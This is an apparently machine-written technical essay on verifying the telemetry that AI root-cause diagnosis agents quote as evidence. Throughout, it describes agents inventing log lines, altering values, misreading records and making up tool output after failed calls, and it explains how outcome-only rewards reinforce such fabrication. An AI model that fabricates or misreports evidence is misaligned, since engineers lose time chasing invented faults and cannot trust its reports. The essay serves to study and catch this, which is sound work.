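# Checking that telemetry quoted in AI diagnosis reports exists and supports the diagnosis

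## Telemetry, diagnosis agents and the reward they are trained on

Telemetry is the data a running software system records about itself, including the messages its programs write, measurements of load and speed, and the path each request takes between services. Engineers read it after a failure to find the cause, which is called root cause analysis. Many now have an AI agent, a language model that can run searches and commands on its own, do the first analysis. The agent then writes a diagnosis report that explains the cause and quotes log lines, error messages and numbers as evidence. Some of that evidence is invented. For example, a report can quote a correctly formatted error message with a plausible timestamp that no program in the system wrote.

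A person who doubts a quoted line can search for it, but this takes time the agent was meant to save. During training and testing, software can do the search, because the failure happens in a test system and the grader (the program that scores the agent's work) can read everything that system recorded. The grader can check each evidence citation, which is a place in the report that quotes or points to a record, value or query to support a claim. It can check separately whether the record exists, whether the agent retrieved it, whether it supports the claim next to it, and whether the diagnosis depends on it, since a citation can pass one of these checks and fail the next.

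### What a system records

Logs are timestamped messages. *OpenRCA* (2025), by Xu, Zhang and colleagues, a benchmark built from 335 real failures in a telecom database system, a bank and an online market, includes this row:

`1614787202,Tomcat01,gc,[CMS-concurrent-mark: 1.623/1.628 secs]`

The fields are the time in seconds since the start of 1970, the component, the log name and the message. This message comes from a Java program clearing unused memory.

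A metric is a number measured repeatedly. The row `1614787200,Tomcat04,OSLinux-CPU_CPU_CPUCpuUtil,26.2957` records one server's processor use as about 26%. An engineer needs the readings before and after this one to see whether 26% is unusual.

A trace follows one request through all the services that handle it. Each step is a span, which carries its own identifier and that of the span that called it. In `1614787518300,MG01,6004,6649,gw9703,71`, the component MG01 handles span 6649, which was called by span 6004, in trace gw9703, and the duration is 71. Span 6004 has a duration of 73, so it spent nearly all of its time waiting for MG01. Timestamps in the same trace can mislead anyone who uses them to check evidence. A span on another machine has a timestamp more than five minutes earlier than that of the span that called it, presumably because the two machines' clocks are out of sync.

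Events record single changes, such as a restart, an edited setting or a new version going live, for example `14:01:00 deployment/cart rollout complete`. A query is a request for any of these. In the language of Loki, a widely used log store, `{app="payments"} |= "Connection is not available"` returns the payments service's log lines that contain that phrase. Reports also cite queries, and a query's result depends on its exact details. If the service name is misspelled, the same query returns nothing, and an agent can easily take that as proof that no errors occurred.

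The *OpenRCA* telemetry totals 68 gigabytes and 523 million lines, and no model reads all of it. An agent receives only what its queries return, so the telemetry can contain records that the agent has never received.

### How a diagnosis agent works

A diagnosis agent reads the alert, queries telemetry and guesses the cause, then keeps running queries to test its guess until it is ready to report. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, says its commercial agent reads the alert, the team's written procedures and earlier investigations of the same alert, then generates several hypotheses and queries data to test each one. Xu and colleagues split the job between two models. One decides what to look at next, going from metrics to traces to logs, and the other writes and runs the Python code that extracts the data.

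Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example from the company's own operations. Roughly 44 tests on a new service had stopped running, and an engineer asked Claude, Anthropic's model, what it saw. Claude found that the tests disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that enables a piece of software) that morning. Such timing is a good lead, but inferring a cause from it is a common mistake. The summary of *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk by Anthropic reliability engineer Palcuie (2026), describes language models as superhuman at observing logs and traces but still weak at telling causation from correlation.

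Most agents write the final report freely, so they can include invented evidence. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) had ordinary code collect and number the telemetry, and used a model called Jev only to choose among options. Because Jev could only pick from a list, it could not make up a log line. In one test, a web server's containers kept running out of memory because a hidden rule cut their limit from 256 to 16 mebibytes as they started. The code prepared 26 evidence items, Jev picked item E10, which recorded the mismatch, and the code assembled the report. This design requires the collecting code to find the relevant facts in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that the code did much of the diagnostic work here. The pipeline was tested five times on each of 21 faults and passed 80 of the 105 diagnoses, with all five attempts passing for 16 faults and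 none passing for the rest.

The best figure for how many teams use such agents comes from a survey by Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for storing and searching telemetry. Splunk surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff in ten countries and published the results in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, 62% frequently rely on AI agents to work out why their systems broke. Cisco's press release, *Splunk State of Observability 2026* (2026), reports that 20% always do so and that Oxford Economics did the fieldwork in February and March.

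In Help Net Security's account of the same survey, 85% called it important to see when a model invents an answer, and 58% said they can reliably catch it. Cisco words the second figure more loosely, saying that 58% claim to be effective at having visibility into AI hallucinations, which covers every AI system a company runs and not just the ones that diagnose failures. The respondents were rating themselves, and Splunk sells tools for the gap the survey describes. The survey did not measure how many invented log lines these teams actually catch. There is some sign that checking by hand slows recovery. 14% said that recovery got slower after agents arrived, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* lists the time spent double-checking agents among the main reasons.

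### Failures with a known cause

To score a diagnosis, a grader needs to know the correct cause, and establishing it for real failures takes a lot of labor. Xu and colleagues started with 1,753 failure records and cut them to 412 to balance the three systems. Three engineers then checked by hand whether the telemetry supported each labeled cause, which left 335 records.

Fault injection avoids most of this work. Researchers break a healthy system on purpose, so they know the cause before the first error appears. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) built 90 such problems on live applications running under Kubernetes, the standard system for managing software in containers. One problem is a few lines of code that give a service the wrong network port, stored with an answer key, a sentence stating that the port is wrong. Other injectors remove a setting a program needs or make a disk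 return read errors. The agent gets tools for querying logs, metrics and traces and must find the cause itself.

Real systems have brief disturbances that are unrelated to the failure being diagnosed, such as a container that crashes and recovers, so Clark and colleagues also inject this kind of noise. With two kinds of noise every five minutes, the diagnosis success rate fell for every agent they tested. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 72.6% to 62.6%. In the transcripts, the agents settled on the first plausible anomaly they found. In several cases they also found evidence of the true cause but set it aside because it didn't fit their explanation.

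Environments like these can train agents as well as test them. Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable pairings of a fault with a component, each a possible training exercise, and say their next step is to build a training environment. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) already presents one for the narrower task of diagnosing broken AI training runs. It has 1,200 generated training tasks, including some designed so that the most striking log line is misleading. The agent returns fault codes, computed quantities and corrected settings, and a program recomputes the right values and gives partial credit.

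### A made-up incident

The following invented incident is the running example from here on. An online shop has a payments service that keeps a pool of open database connections and lends them to incoming requests. At 14:02:10 a configuration change cuts the pool from 50 connections to 5. Requests begin to queue and time out after 30 seconds, so the first errors appear at 14:02:41, and 412 of them match the pattern "Connection is not available, request timed out after 30000ms". The checkout page depends on payments, and its 99th-percentile latency (the time within which 99 of 100 requests finish) reaches 31 seconds. A new version of the shopping cart, unrelated to the failure, had finished deploying at 14:01.

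The agent's report correctly gives the reduced connection limit as the cause but wrongly adds that the cart deployment contributed. It contains five citations.

| Citation | What the agent cites | How it compares with the records |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The connection timeout error | Real, and the agent retrieved it |
| C2 | Checkout latency of 45 s | Wrong value: the latency reached 31 s |
| C3 | An out-of-memory kill | Invented: no such record exists |
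| C4 | The cart deployment, as a contributing cause | Real and retrieved, but it shows only that a deployment finished |
| C5 | The configuration change at 14:02:10 | Real, but no tool ever returned it to the agent |

An engineer who reads this report gets the right answer but may still waste an hour investigating a memory problem that never happened, or roll back a harmless cart release.

### What the reward reinforces

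Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times and making the higher-scoring behavior more likely. For tasks with checkable answers, a program commonly gives the score instead of human raters. *Know What You Know* (2026) defines this setup as one where the program scores only the final answer it extracts from the model's response.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) sets out the arithmetic for agents that repair software, and it carries over to diagnosis unchanged. The model makes several attempts at the same task. Each earns a reward R of 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each attempt with its group:

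A = (R − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The advantage A determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that attempt. Suppose an agent investigates the payments failure eight times and names the connection limit in two of those attempts. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two successes each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six failures each get about −0.58.

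The advantage applies to the whole attempt. Suppose one of the two successful reports cites only records the agent retrieved, and the other is the report in the table. Both get +1.73, so training makes the second report's wording more likely, including both the correct cause and the invented out-of-memory kill. If all eight attempts name the connection limit, every advantage is zero, and training on that group does not discourage invented telemetry, however much of it the reports contain.

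Rewarding an agent for finding the right cause does encourage it somewhat to read the telemetry, since an agent that does so will usually find the cause more often than one that guesses. But the citations in its report don't affect the score, and a lucky guess also earns full marks. *DataTrace* (2026) warns that a correct label can accompany an ungrounded investigation.

More detailed grading of the answer still doesn't check whether the quoted telemetry exists. Clark and colleagues give a language model the known cause, the agent's report and nine yes/no questions, three each on where the fault is, what it is and how far its effects reach. The model's verdicts match a human expert's in 95% of a sample of 100, so the method works well as a test of the stated cause. But the model gets no telemetry, and none of the questions is about whether a quoted record exists. The payments report should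 fail the question about blaming components that played no part, because of the cart deployment. It would then score 8/9, above the pass mark of 7/9. It might also fail the question on symptoms, because of the 45-second latency and the memory kill, but 7/9 would still be above the threshold of 0.70 that Su and colleagues used with the same questions.

A grader that compares the diagnosis with an answer key can catch an invented cause when the agent gives it as the diagnosis. In one of Clark and colleagues' runs, the agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds in real traces and blamed a nonexistent network rule that it said added 150 milliseconds in each direction. The true cause was a memory-management setting, so the comparison would expose the error. If the agent had named the right setting and cited the invented rule as a side effect, the comparison would have been much less likely to reveal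 the invention.

A diagnosis can be scored as correct even when its reason doesn't match the answer key. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the agent had to name the component behind a failure at the bank. It named the server Tomcat01 and concluded from its logs that the server had lost network packets and possibly had a memory leak. The answer key also listed Tomcat01, but gave network latency as the reason. The scoring program counted the answer as correct because the component matched and the task hadn't asked for a reason.

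The textbook remedy is to reward the steps as well as the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these process rewards and notes that they give denser feedback but are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier for a model to exploit. For quoted telemetry, collection may be the easier part because the test system has already recorded the data. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) injects overlapping faults into a live system on a fixed schedule, saves each run in a sealed bundle and computes every score afterward from the recorded system evidence. Such evidence consists of environment records, which are telemetry that a grader can read without going through the agent. A grader can use these records to look up the out-of-memory kill in C3 and find that it isn't there.

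## What counts as invented evidence, and how often it appears

The out-of-memory kill in C3 is easy to catch with a lookup. Researchers also use "hallucination" for errors in which every quoted word is real, and looking up the quotation doesn't expose those. Separating five faults helps make sense of the published rates.

### Five faults

An existence check tests whether the cited item is in the environment's records. The table shows how the check handles each fault. C2 and C3 come from the agent's report on the payments failure, and the other examples are new.

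| Fault | Example | Does an existence check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent record | The out-of-memory kill (C3) | Yes |
| Altered content | Checkout latency of 45 s instead of 31 s (C2) | Yes, if it compares the value itself |
| Misread record | The agent quotes the connection timeout correctly but takes it to mean that the database is down | No |
| Wrong attribution | The agent counts 412 timeouts in the payments log and reports them as the cart's | Only if the citation names the cart |
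| Imagined tool output | A log query fails, and the agent reports the lines it expected to get | Only if those lines match no real record |

Fabricated evidence is cited telemetry that matches nothing in the environment's records, which includes both nonexistent records and altered content. Detecting altered content takes a more careful lookup, because a program that only confirms that checkout has a latency reading would accept the altered value of 45 seconds.

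An agent misreads a record when it quotes the record accurately but draws the wrong conclusion from it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that takes an alert for falling memory use as a sign of high memory use. An existence check passes this alert because it exists. Catching the mistake requires a support check, which tests whether the cited item supports the claim.

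Wrong attribution can easily happen in a two-model design like Xu and colleagues'. If the code-writing model filters on the wrong server, the resulting number is real but describes a different machine. A program can catch this error by checking the number against the readings of the server named in the report. If the report doesn't name a server, the program can only check whether the number appears anywhere in the records, so it will accept the misattributed number.

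An agent can also invent a tool's output and then rely on it. In another example from Riddell and colleagues, the model writes that it can't call its tools and will assume the log shows a refused connection. Its final answer then treats the refused connection as something it observed. An existence check catches this if the log contains no such line. But refused connections are common in failing systems, and if the log happens to contain one, the citation passes. A retrieval check, which tests whether a tool returned the cited item to the agent during the investigation, would show that the agent had guessed.

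Sometimes an agent cites real text that comes from the wrong place. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes four fabrications in one production agent system. In all four, the surrounding software put stray material into the model's context, and the model built a confident account around it. This material included error messages that leaked into a cache and old alerts left in the chat history. An old alert is a genuine record, so an existence check that ignores timestamps would pass it. The paper's remedy is to clean the context and label where each item came from. Four incidents in one system can't show how common this is elsewhere.

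### Alerts that weren't in the list

Riddell and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios with six open models of 3 billion to 104 billion parameters. The scenarios used 152 faults from a test application called MicroSS and 148 from the online market in *OpenRCA*. Ordinary code first reduced the raw telemetry to a list of alerts, for example by issuing an "up" alert when a metric rose more than three standard deviations above its mean. Each model received this list in its prompt, rather than searching the telemetry itself, and had to rank the three most likely causes and justify each one.

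The models worked in up to three ways. In the first, a model read everything and answered in a single pass. In ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and calling tools that looked up components, their alerts and the connections between them. In Plan-and-Execute, it wrote a plan, then carried it out with the same tools.

The researchers identified 16 failure types in 170 outputs, and GPT-5 then checked 3,073 transcripts for them. One type was fabricated evidence. Following its instructions, GPT-5 scanned the supplied alerts up to three times for the component, metric and time given in each piece of evidence, accepting close matches. If it found nothing, it marked the evidence as fabricated.

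The master's thesis behind the paper, Riddell's *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), gives the share of transcripts with each failure. These are six of the 16:

| Failure | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Misread metric | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Imagined tool output | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Unsupported causal claim | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
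| Evidence too weak for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Fixing on one hypothesis too early | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |

About half of the transcripts contained at least one invented alert, metric, log line or trace. This is striking because the models had just received the complete list of alerts and only had to refer to it correctly, not find a record among millions of lines.

The figure counts transcripts with at least one invented item in any of the three hypotheses, so it doesn't mean that half of all citations were invented. Riddell and colleagues noticed models padding their answers with second and third hypotheses because the task required them, which may account for some of the inventions. The models were also weak at the task. The best one had the right component and fault type among its three hypotheses in 36% of MicroSS cases and 9% of market cases.

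GPT-5 also could compare citations only with the alerts, not with the telemetry behind them. If a model cited a normal processor reading that never triggered an alert, GPT-5 would mark it as fabricated even if the reading was in the original data. A grader with access to all the environment records would find that the reading existed but that the model had never retrieved it.

The 28% to 31% figure for misread metrics is probably too low, because GPT-5 was instructed to skip the remaining checks on a hypothesis, including the one for misreading, once it found fabricated evidence.

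The figures also don't show that tools reduce fabrication. One of the six models, a version of DeepSeek-R1, couldn't call tools, so it was used only in the single-pass runs. The two smallest models, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.2, failed to complete 87.3% and 77.3% of their Plan-and-Execute runs, and a run that ends early may have few claims to check.

To test the labels, two of the researchers independently reviewed 30 transcripts. The paper reports high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. It doesn't make clear whether this measures agreement between the two reviewers or between them and GPT-5, and it gives no separate figure for fabricated evidence. The judge's rate is good enough to show that invention was common in these models, but it would be a poor basis for comparing two agents a few points apart.

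### Fabrication and wrong answers

One might expect the transcripts with invented alerts to be the ones with wrong answers. Riddell and colleagues tested this for every failure type by computing a risk difference:

RD = P(correct | failure present) − P(correct | failure absent)

They also computed the relative risk (RR), the first probability divided by the second. For example, if 10% of the transcripts with a failure and 30% of those without it were correct, RD would be −0.20 and RR would be 0.33.

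Four failures had the clearest link to wrong answers: fixing on one hypothesis too early, repeating a plan without making progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim after later evidence contradicted it. When any of these was present, accuracy was at least 15 percentage points lower, and a correct answer was at least 45% less likely. Fabricated evidence was not one of the four. It is around the middle of the twelve failures in the thesis's chart for naming the right component, and it isn't among the twelve in the chart for naming the right type of fault.

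An agent can quote every alert correctly and still blame the first suspicious component it sees, so training it to stop inventing records won't necessarily make its diagnoses more accurate.

However, the researchers' counting method may hide some of the harm. A transcript counted as correct if any of its three hypotheses was right, and as containing fabrication if any of them cited an invented item, so the right answer and the invention could be in different hypotheses. Riddell and colleagues attribute an odd result elsewhere in their data to this method. Transcripts with too little evidence for a claim were more often correct than the others.

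In the ReAct runs, transcripts with imagined tool output were at least 1.49 times as likely to be correct as those without it. One possible reason is that the two Qwen models named the cause comparatively well and also had many failures of this general kind, which would make the failure look helpful when all the models are pooled. If that is the whole explanation, the pattern matters little for training, which compares a model's attempts only with that same model's other attempts. If the pattern also holds within a single model, rewarding only the right cause would reinforce imagined tool output.

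Riddell warns of wasted time and misguided fixes, the same harms as in the payments incident, even when the diagnosis is correct. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), another diagnosis benchmark, describes three cases in which agents reached the correct diagnosis without inspecting any of the records needed to establish the cause. The main reason to check citations is to prevent harms like those Riddell warns of, since there is little evidence that checking would improve accuracy.

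### Real data, wrongly read

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, studied agents that had to search raw telemetry. They ran five models on all 335 *OpenRCA* failures using Xu and colleagues' two-model agent, 1,675 runs in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it got the component, time and reason all right in only 12.5% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 did worst, at 3.9%.

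The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read the transcripts and describe any failures it saw. They grouped these failures into 12 types, wrote a yes/no question for each, and had Opus 4.5 reread the transcripts and answer the questions. They verified its classifications by hand.

The most common failure was "hallucination in interpretation", which occurred in 71.2% of runs. It was defined by the question "Did the agent misinterpret what the data means?" In these cases the code returned real results, but the model directing the investigation gave them a coherent meaning that the values didn't support. Most of these cases are the misread-record fault, which an existence check would not catch. The 71.2% figure is therefore not the rate at which agents make up telemetry.

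*Cloud-OpsBench* also describes agents that retrieve useful evidence and then misinterpret it or give it too little weight, but its analysis of examples doesn't estimate how often this happens. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) offers a way to distinguish misread evidence from missing evidence. A second agent is given the correct cause of a failure that the original system got wrong, and it tries to build a chain of evidence to that cause from the anomalies the system had extracted. The method labels the error as bad reasoning if the second agent succeeds, and as a lack of usable evidence in the extracted data if it doesn't. These labels agreed with those of two site reliability engineers. However, an agent that already knows the answer may find a chain that nobody could have recognized beforehand, so the method could attribute too many errors to reasoning.

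Kim and colleagues also found misattributed evidence, which is similar to the wrong-attribution fault, in 3.4% of steps. The directing model saw only a plain-language summary of each result, not the code that produced it. When the code ran a different analysis from the one requested, the directing model could not detect the mismatch and treated the result as if it came from the requested analysis.

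The 3.4% can't be compared directly with the 71.2%, because it counts steps and the 71.2% counts whole runs. It represents 73 cases, which implies about 2,150 steps. At the reported average of 11.1 steps per run, the full set would have about 18,600 steps, so the researchers seem to have labeled only part of it. If the cases were spread evenly and independently, about a third of all 11-step runs would contain one. The real share is probably lower, because the cases cluster by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had none, while Claude Sonnet 4 had them in 6.4% of steps. In 18.8% of steps, the code didn't match the instruction, and each mismatch could have led to misattribution.

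### What prompting did and didn't change

The simplest remedy would be to tell the agent to be more careful. Kim and colleagues tried two such prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the bank tasks. One required an explicit hypothesis for each category of metric, so that the agent wouldn't skip any. The other described the common failures and told the agent to avoid them.

Neither prompt made the agent meaningfully better at finding the cause. The first got the agent to consider metrics it had previously ignored, such as memory use, but it still misread them at a similar rate. With the second, the agent acknowledged the warnings in its reasoning and then made the same mistakes.

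The accuracy result is weaker than it sounds because Sonnet 4 had fully solved only 4.4% of the bank tasks before the change. That would be about three tasks out of 70, so a modest improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. The misreading result is more informative because the starting rate was so high that a large drop should have been visible. Both results come from a single model, which the researchers chose because it had the lowest accuracy.

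Similarly, *Log-Insight* (2026) reports that telling a model to use only the supplied evidence isn't enough, because models still fall back on their training when the evidence is ambiguous. The paper describes a system that turns logs into statistics before a model reads them. The system attaches explicit probabilities to the evidence, so the model would have to contradict a stated number to invent a different explanation.

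Giving each model more of the other's work worked better. Kim and colleagues had the code-writing model return its code and full output along with its summary, and gave it more of the directing model's analysis. Communication failures between the two fell by about 14 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 15 for Sonnet 4. Fully correct diagnoses in the bank experiments also increased, but only by one or two in the cases reported. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, went from one to three.

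Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent's design is the main cause of misreading, since all five models had similarly high rates, from 66.9% to 79.5%. But all five models ran in the same design, so they could instead share a weakness. Riddell and colleagues used much simpler agents and still found misread metrics in more than a quarter of transcripts, which suggests that the models are at least partly responsible. Under either explanation, it makes sense to add a module that compares the agent's interpretations with the raw data, as Kim and colleagues suggest. This would be a form of support check.

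### Newer models

All of these rates come from models released in 2025 or earlier. For newer models, the closest measurements are Anthropic's tests of imagined tool output. In one test, the model gets a task that requires a tool it doesn't have, and the score is the share of prompts in which it doesn't make up a result. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a score of 84.8% for that model, against 61.8% for Haiku 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out a tool call and its result as if they had queried a database, while Mythos Preview wrote that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

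Mashable (2026) reports 89.5% for Opus 4.7 on the same test. In a companion test, whose prompts depend on missing context, Opus 4.7 scored 91.8% and Mythos Preview 93.8%.

The improvement since Opus 4.6 is large enough that Riddell and colleagues' fabrication rates may be far too high for current models. The scores still can't be converted into a rate for diagnosis reports. The tests put the model in a situation that encourages invention, whereas a diagnosis agent usually has working tools and is in that situation only when one fails or returns nothing. But an agent makes many tool calls in one investigation, so even a small chance of invention on each call can add up. The tests also don't measure the misreading of real data, the most common failure in Kim and colleagues' runs.

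Other published results are less directly related to telemetry. Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 over Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives a hallucination rate of 4.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's launch post briefly showed as 2%. That rate comes from a general benchmark and doesn't measure how often the model would invent a log line after a failed query.

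User reports suggest that the problem persists despite the better scores. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page on an independent site, collects complaints about a model newer than Opus 4.7. In one complaint, some tool calls in a simultaneous batch stopped early or seemed to return nothing, and the model made up the missing output and an instruction the user had never given.

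## Whether a quoted log line or error message exists

Checking C3 means searching the payments logs for an out-of-memory kill, and the hard part is deciding what counts as a match. Agents cut long lines short, leave out timestamps and copy text that a terminal has broken across two rows, so a search for identical text rejects some good citations (false rejections). A looser search can accept a bad citation, such as a line in which the agent changed the host name (a false acceptance).

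In Riddell and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did the searching. Ordinary code is the better choice because models can fail to detect that text is missing. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could detect wrong legal citations, including hard ones that name the right court case but the wrong page. GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the hard ones in the basic setup. Among those it missed that contained a quotation, 92% quoted words that weren't on the cited page, so a string search would have caught most of those misses. *TimeStampEval* (2025) had models look for passages in the transcript of the wrong day. Gemini 2.5 Flash never returned a location for an absent passage of one to three sentences, but it did so in 2 of 18 attempts with five-sentence passages (11.1%) and 3 of 18 with ten-sentence passages (16.7%). These samples are small, but a string search doesn't return locations for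 absent text.

### A citation that code can look up

Code needs the evidence in a fixed form. *ASTRA* (2026), a system that analyzes support tickets for wireless network equipment, instructs its log-reading model to quote at least one log line for every finding. That is an instruction and not a check, since an invented line would satisfy it just as well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had models answer medical questions and attach to each claim a marker with two parts, the identifier of a guideline section and a short quote copied from it. Telemetry needs a few more fields. C1 could look like this:

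```
source:    logs
component: payments
time:      14:02:41
quote:     "Connection is not available, request timed out after 30000ms"
record:    (optional identifier)
```

Quoted telemetry is much easier to look up when it has an identifier. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents reconstruct cyberattacks from logs, stores each piece of telemetry as a card with an identifier, a source, a type, the content and usually a time. Agents cite cards by identifier, so a program can check whether a card exists without comparing any text. But an agent can cite a real card and misquote it, so a grader should still compare the quote with the card's content.

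Identifiers work only if the environment keeps the table that links each one to its record. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used saved runs of a simulated banking agent that cited its inputs by labels such as `in-3`. Two models had to work out which records the labels referred to. In 28 cases, this was impossible to determine without the linking table. When the researchers withheld it, Anthropic's Sonnet still named a record in 26 of these cases and was right in 22. A model used as a grader could guess in the same way and be right often enough to look reliable.

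### The lookup step by step

1. **Extract.** The grader reads every citation block in the report. A block without a source, a component or a quote fails.
2. **Locate.** It opens the stated source and component and collects the records within a few seconds of the stated time. If the citation has an identifier, it fetches that record.
3. **Normalize.** It puts the quote and the records into the same format.
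4. **Compare.** It compares the quote with each record.
5. **Widen the search.** If nothing matches, it searches the component's whole log, then the other components.
6. **Return a verdict.** The verdict is "found", "found elsewhere", "altered" or "not found", along with the identifiers of any matching records, which the later checks need.

Searching beyond the cited location distinguishes a real quote with a wrong reference from an invented one. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions with quotes from research articles and line numbers for each quote. For DeepSeek V3.2, 71.4% of the quotes appeared word for word on the cited lines and 77.0% appeared somewhere in the cited article, so about 5.6% were real but had the wrong line numbers. In telemetry, an old alert that an agent presents as new would also count as "found elsewhere".

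Normalization removes differences that carry no information. The grader replaces every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks with one space and strips terminal color codes. It decodes escapes, because a JSON log has `\"` where the agent may have seen a plain quotation mark. It also converts timestamps to one format and time zone, so that 15:02:41 in an engineer's local time can match 14:02:41 in the log.

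Whether letter case must match is less clear. Yun and colleagues required it to match, while Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in case and minor differences in symbols. For telemetry, it seems reasonable to ignore case in ordinary words but not in identifiers, since two identifiers can differ only by case. The grader should never round or remove digits.

### Exact and approximate matching

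Suppose the full record behind C1, after its timestamp, is this:

`payments-2 ERROR 08001 Connection is not available, request timed out after 30000ms`

Here `payments-2` is the host and `08001` is a standard database code for a failed connection. The simplest comparison tests whether the record contains the quote exactly. Approximate matching instead counts edits, the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other:

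similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer string

The record has 83 characters. The table applies both methods to four possible quotes.

| Quote | Honest? | Exact match? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1: the whole line, with a terminal break that leaves `avail able` | Yes | No | 98.8% |
| Q2: the whole line, with host `payments-3` | No | No | 98.8% |
| Q3: the whole line, with code `28000` | No | No | 97.6% |
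| Q4: `Connection is not available, request timed out` | Yes | Yes | 55.4% |

A threshold of 90% accepts the changed host (Q2) and the changed code (Q3) but rejects the faithful shortened quote (Q4). The changed code, `28000`, means that the database refused the login, so an engineer who reads it will start checking passwords. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept Q4 also accepts Q2 and Q3, and any threshold high enough to reject Q2 also rejects the faithful quote with a broken word (Q1), which has the same score.

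Comparing words instead of characters has the same problem. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses the novelty of research papers, checks a model's quotes with the ratio 2M/T, where M is the number of matching tokens (words or similar units) and T is the total number of tokens in both texts. If a quote fails, the system withdraws any finding of prior work that depends on it. When the payments line is split at spaces, the genuine Q4 scores 14/19, or 74%, while a full line with the wrong host and code scores 20/24, or 83%.

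*SCOPE* (2026), a paper on log parsing, observes that log messages contain far fewer variable tokens than constant ones. A similarity score for the whole line therefore depends mostly on words that stay the same each time the program prints the message, and hardly at all on the host or code that distinguishes one event from another.

Exact matching rejects both altered lines and accepts the shortened one, so it is the better of the two. But it still rejects the broken word, and it can accept a wrong value, because `after 3000` is part of `after 30000ms`. The grader can avoid accepting such values by requiring a quote to begin and end at word boundaries. If the agent's tool cut the line mid-word and the quote ends in an ellipsis, the grader can drop the partial word before matching.

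### Splitting a line into fixed text and fields

A line of program code prints each log message by filling a few values into fixed text, called the template. A log parser recovers the templates from the log, usually without the program code, so a grader can treat the fixed text and the values differently.

Drain is a widely used parser. He, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *A Directed Acyclic Graph Approach to Online Log Parsing*, describe how it sorts each incoming message. It first replaces variables of known types, such as network addresses, using short patterns that the user supplies. It then narrows the candidates to templates with the same number of tokens, and narrows them again by the first or last word, preferring one without digits. Finally it scores the message against each remaining template:

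simSeq = Σ equ(mᵢ, tᵢ) / n

Here mᵢ and tᵢ are the tokens at position i in the message and the template. The function equ is 1 if they are the same fixed word and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of fixed words in the template. If the best score is high enough, the message joins that template, and any position where the two differ becomes a wildcard.

logpai's *Drain3*, a current version of the software, illustrates this with the messages `user davidoh logged in` and `user eranr logged in`. After the first, the template is simply that message. The second turns the name into a wildcard, giving `user <:*:> logged in`. Drain therefore can't tell that a word is variable until it has seen two different values, unless one of the user's patterns covers it. An error that occurred once may have a template in which everything looks fixed.

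The grader first moves the host, level and code into separate fields, since logpai advises giving Drain only the free text. The template for the payments error is then `Connection is not available, request timed out after <*>`. The message in C1 matches all eight fixed words and scores 1. It would also score 1 if the agent had written `3000ms`, because the formula ignores wildcards. A template match therefore shows only that the system writes messages of this kind, not that it wrote this particular message.

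Drain can also fail to match a shortened quote to its template. The message has nine tokens and Q4 has seven, so Drain would compare Q4 only with seven-token templates and miss the right one. The grader can avoid this by running Drain only on the environment's records and then aligning the quote with the resulting templates itself.

### Fixed text loosely, fields exactly

Matching the fixed text loosely and the variable fields exactly works better than any single threshold. Every value in the quote must equal the value in the same position of a single record, so a quote fails if its host matches only one record and its code matches only another. A quote may omit fields, since that only makes it less specific.

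C1 passes this rule because its eight fixed words match and its one field, `30000ms`, is correct. Of the four quotes in the table, Q1 passes once the grader ignores spaces inside fixed words, and Q4, which has no fields, also passes. Q3 fails because its code is wrong. Q2 fails unless `payments-3` logged its own timeout at that moment, in which case the quote is true of that record.

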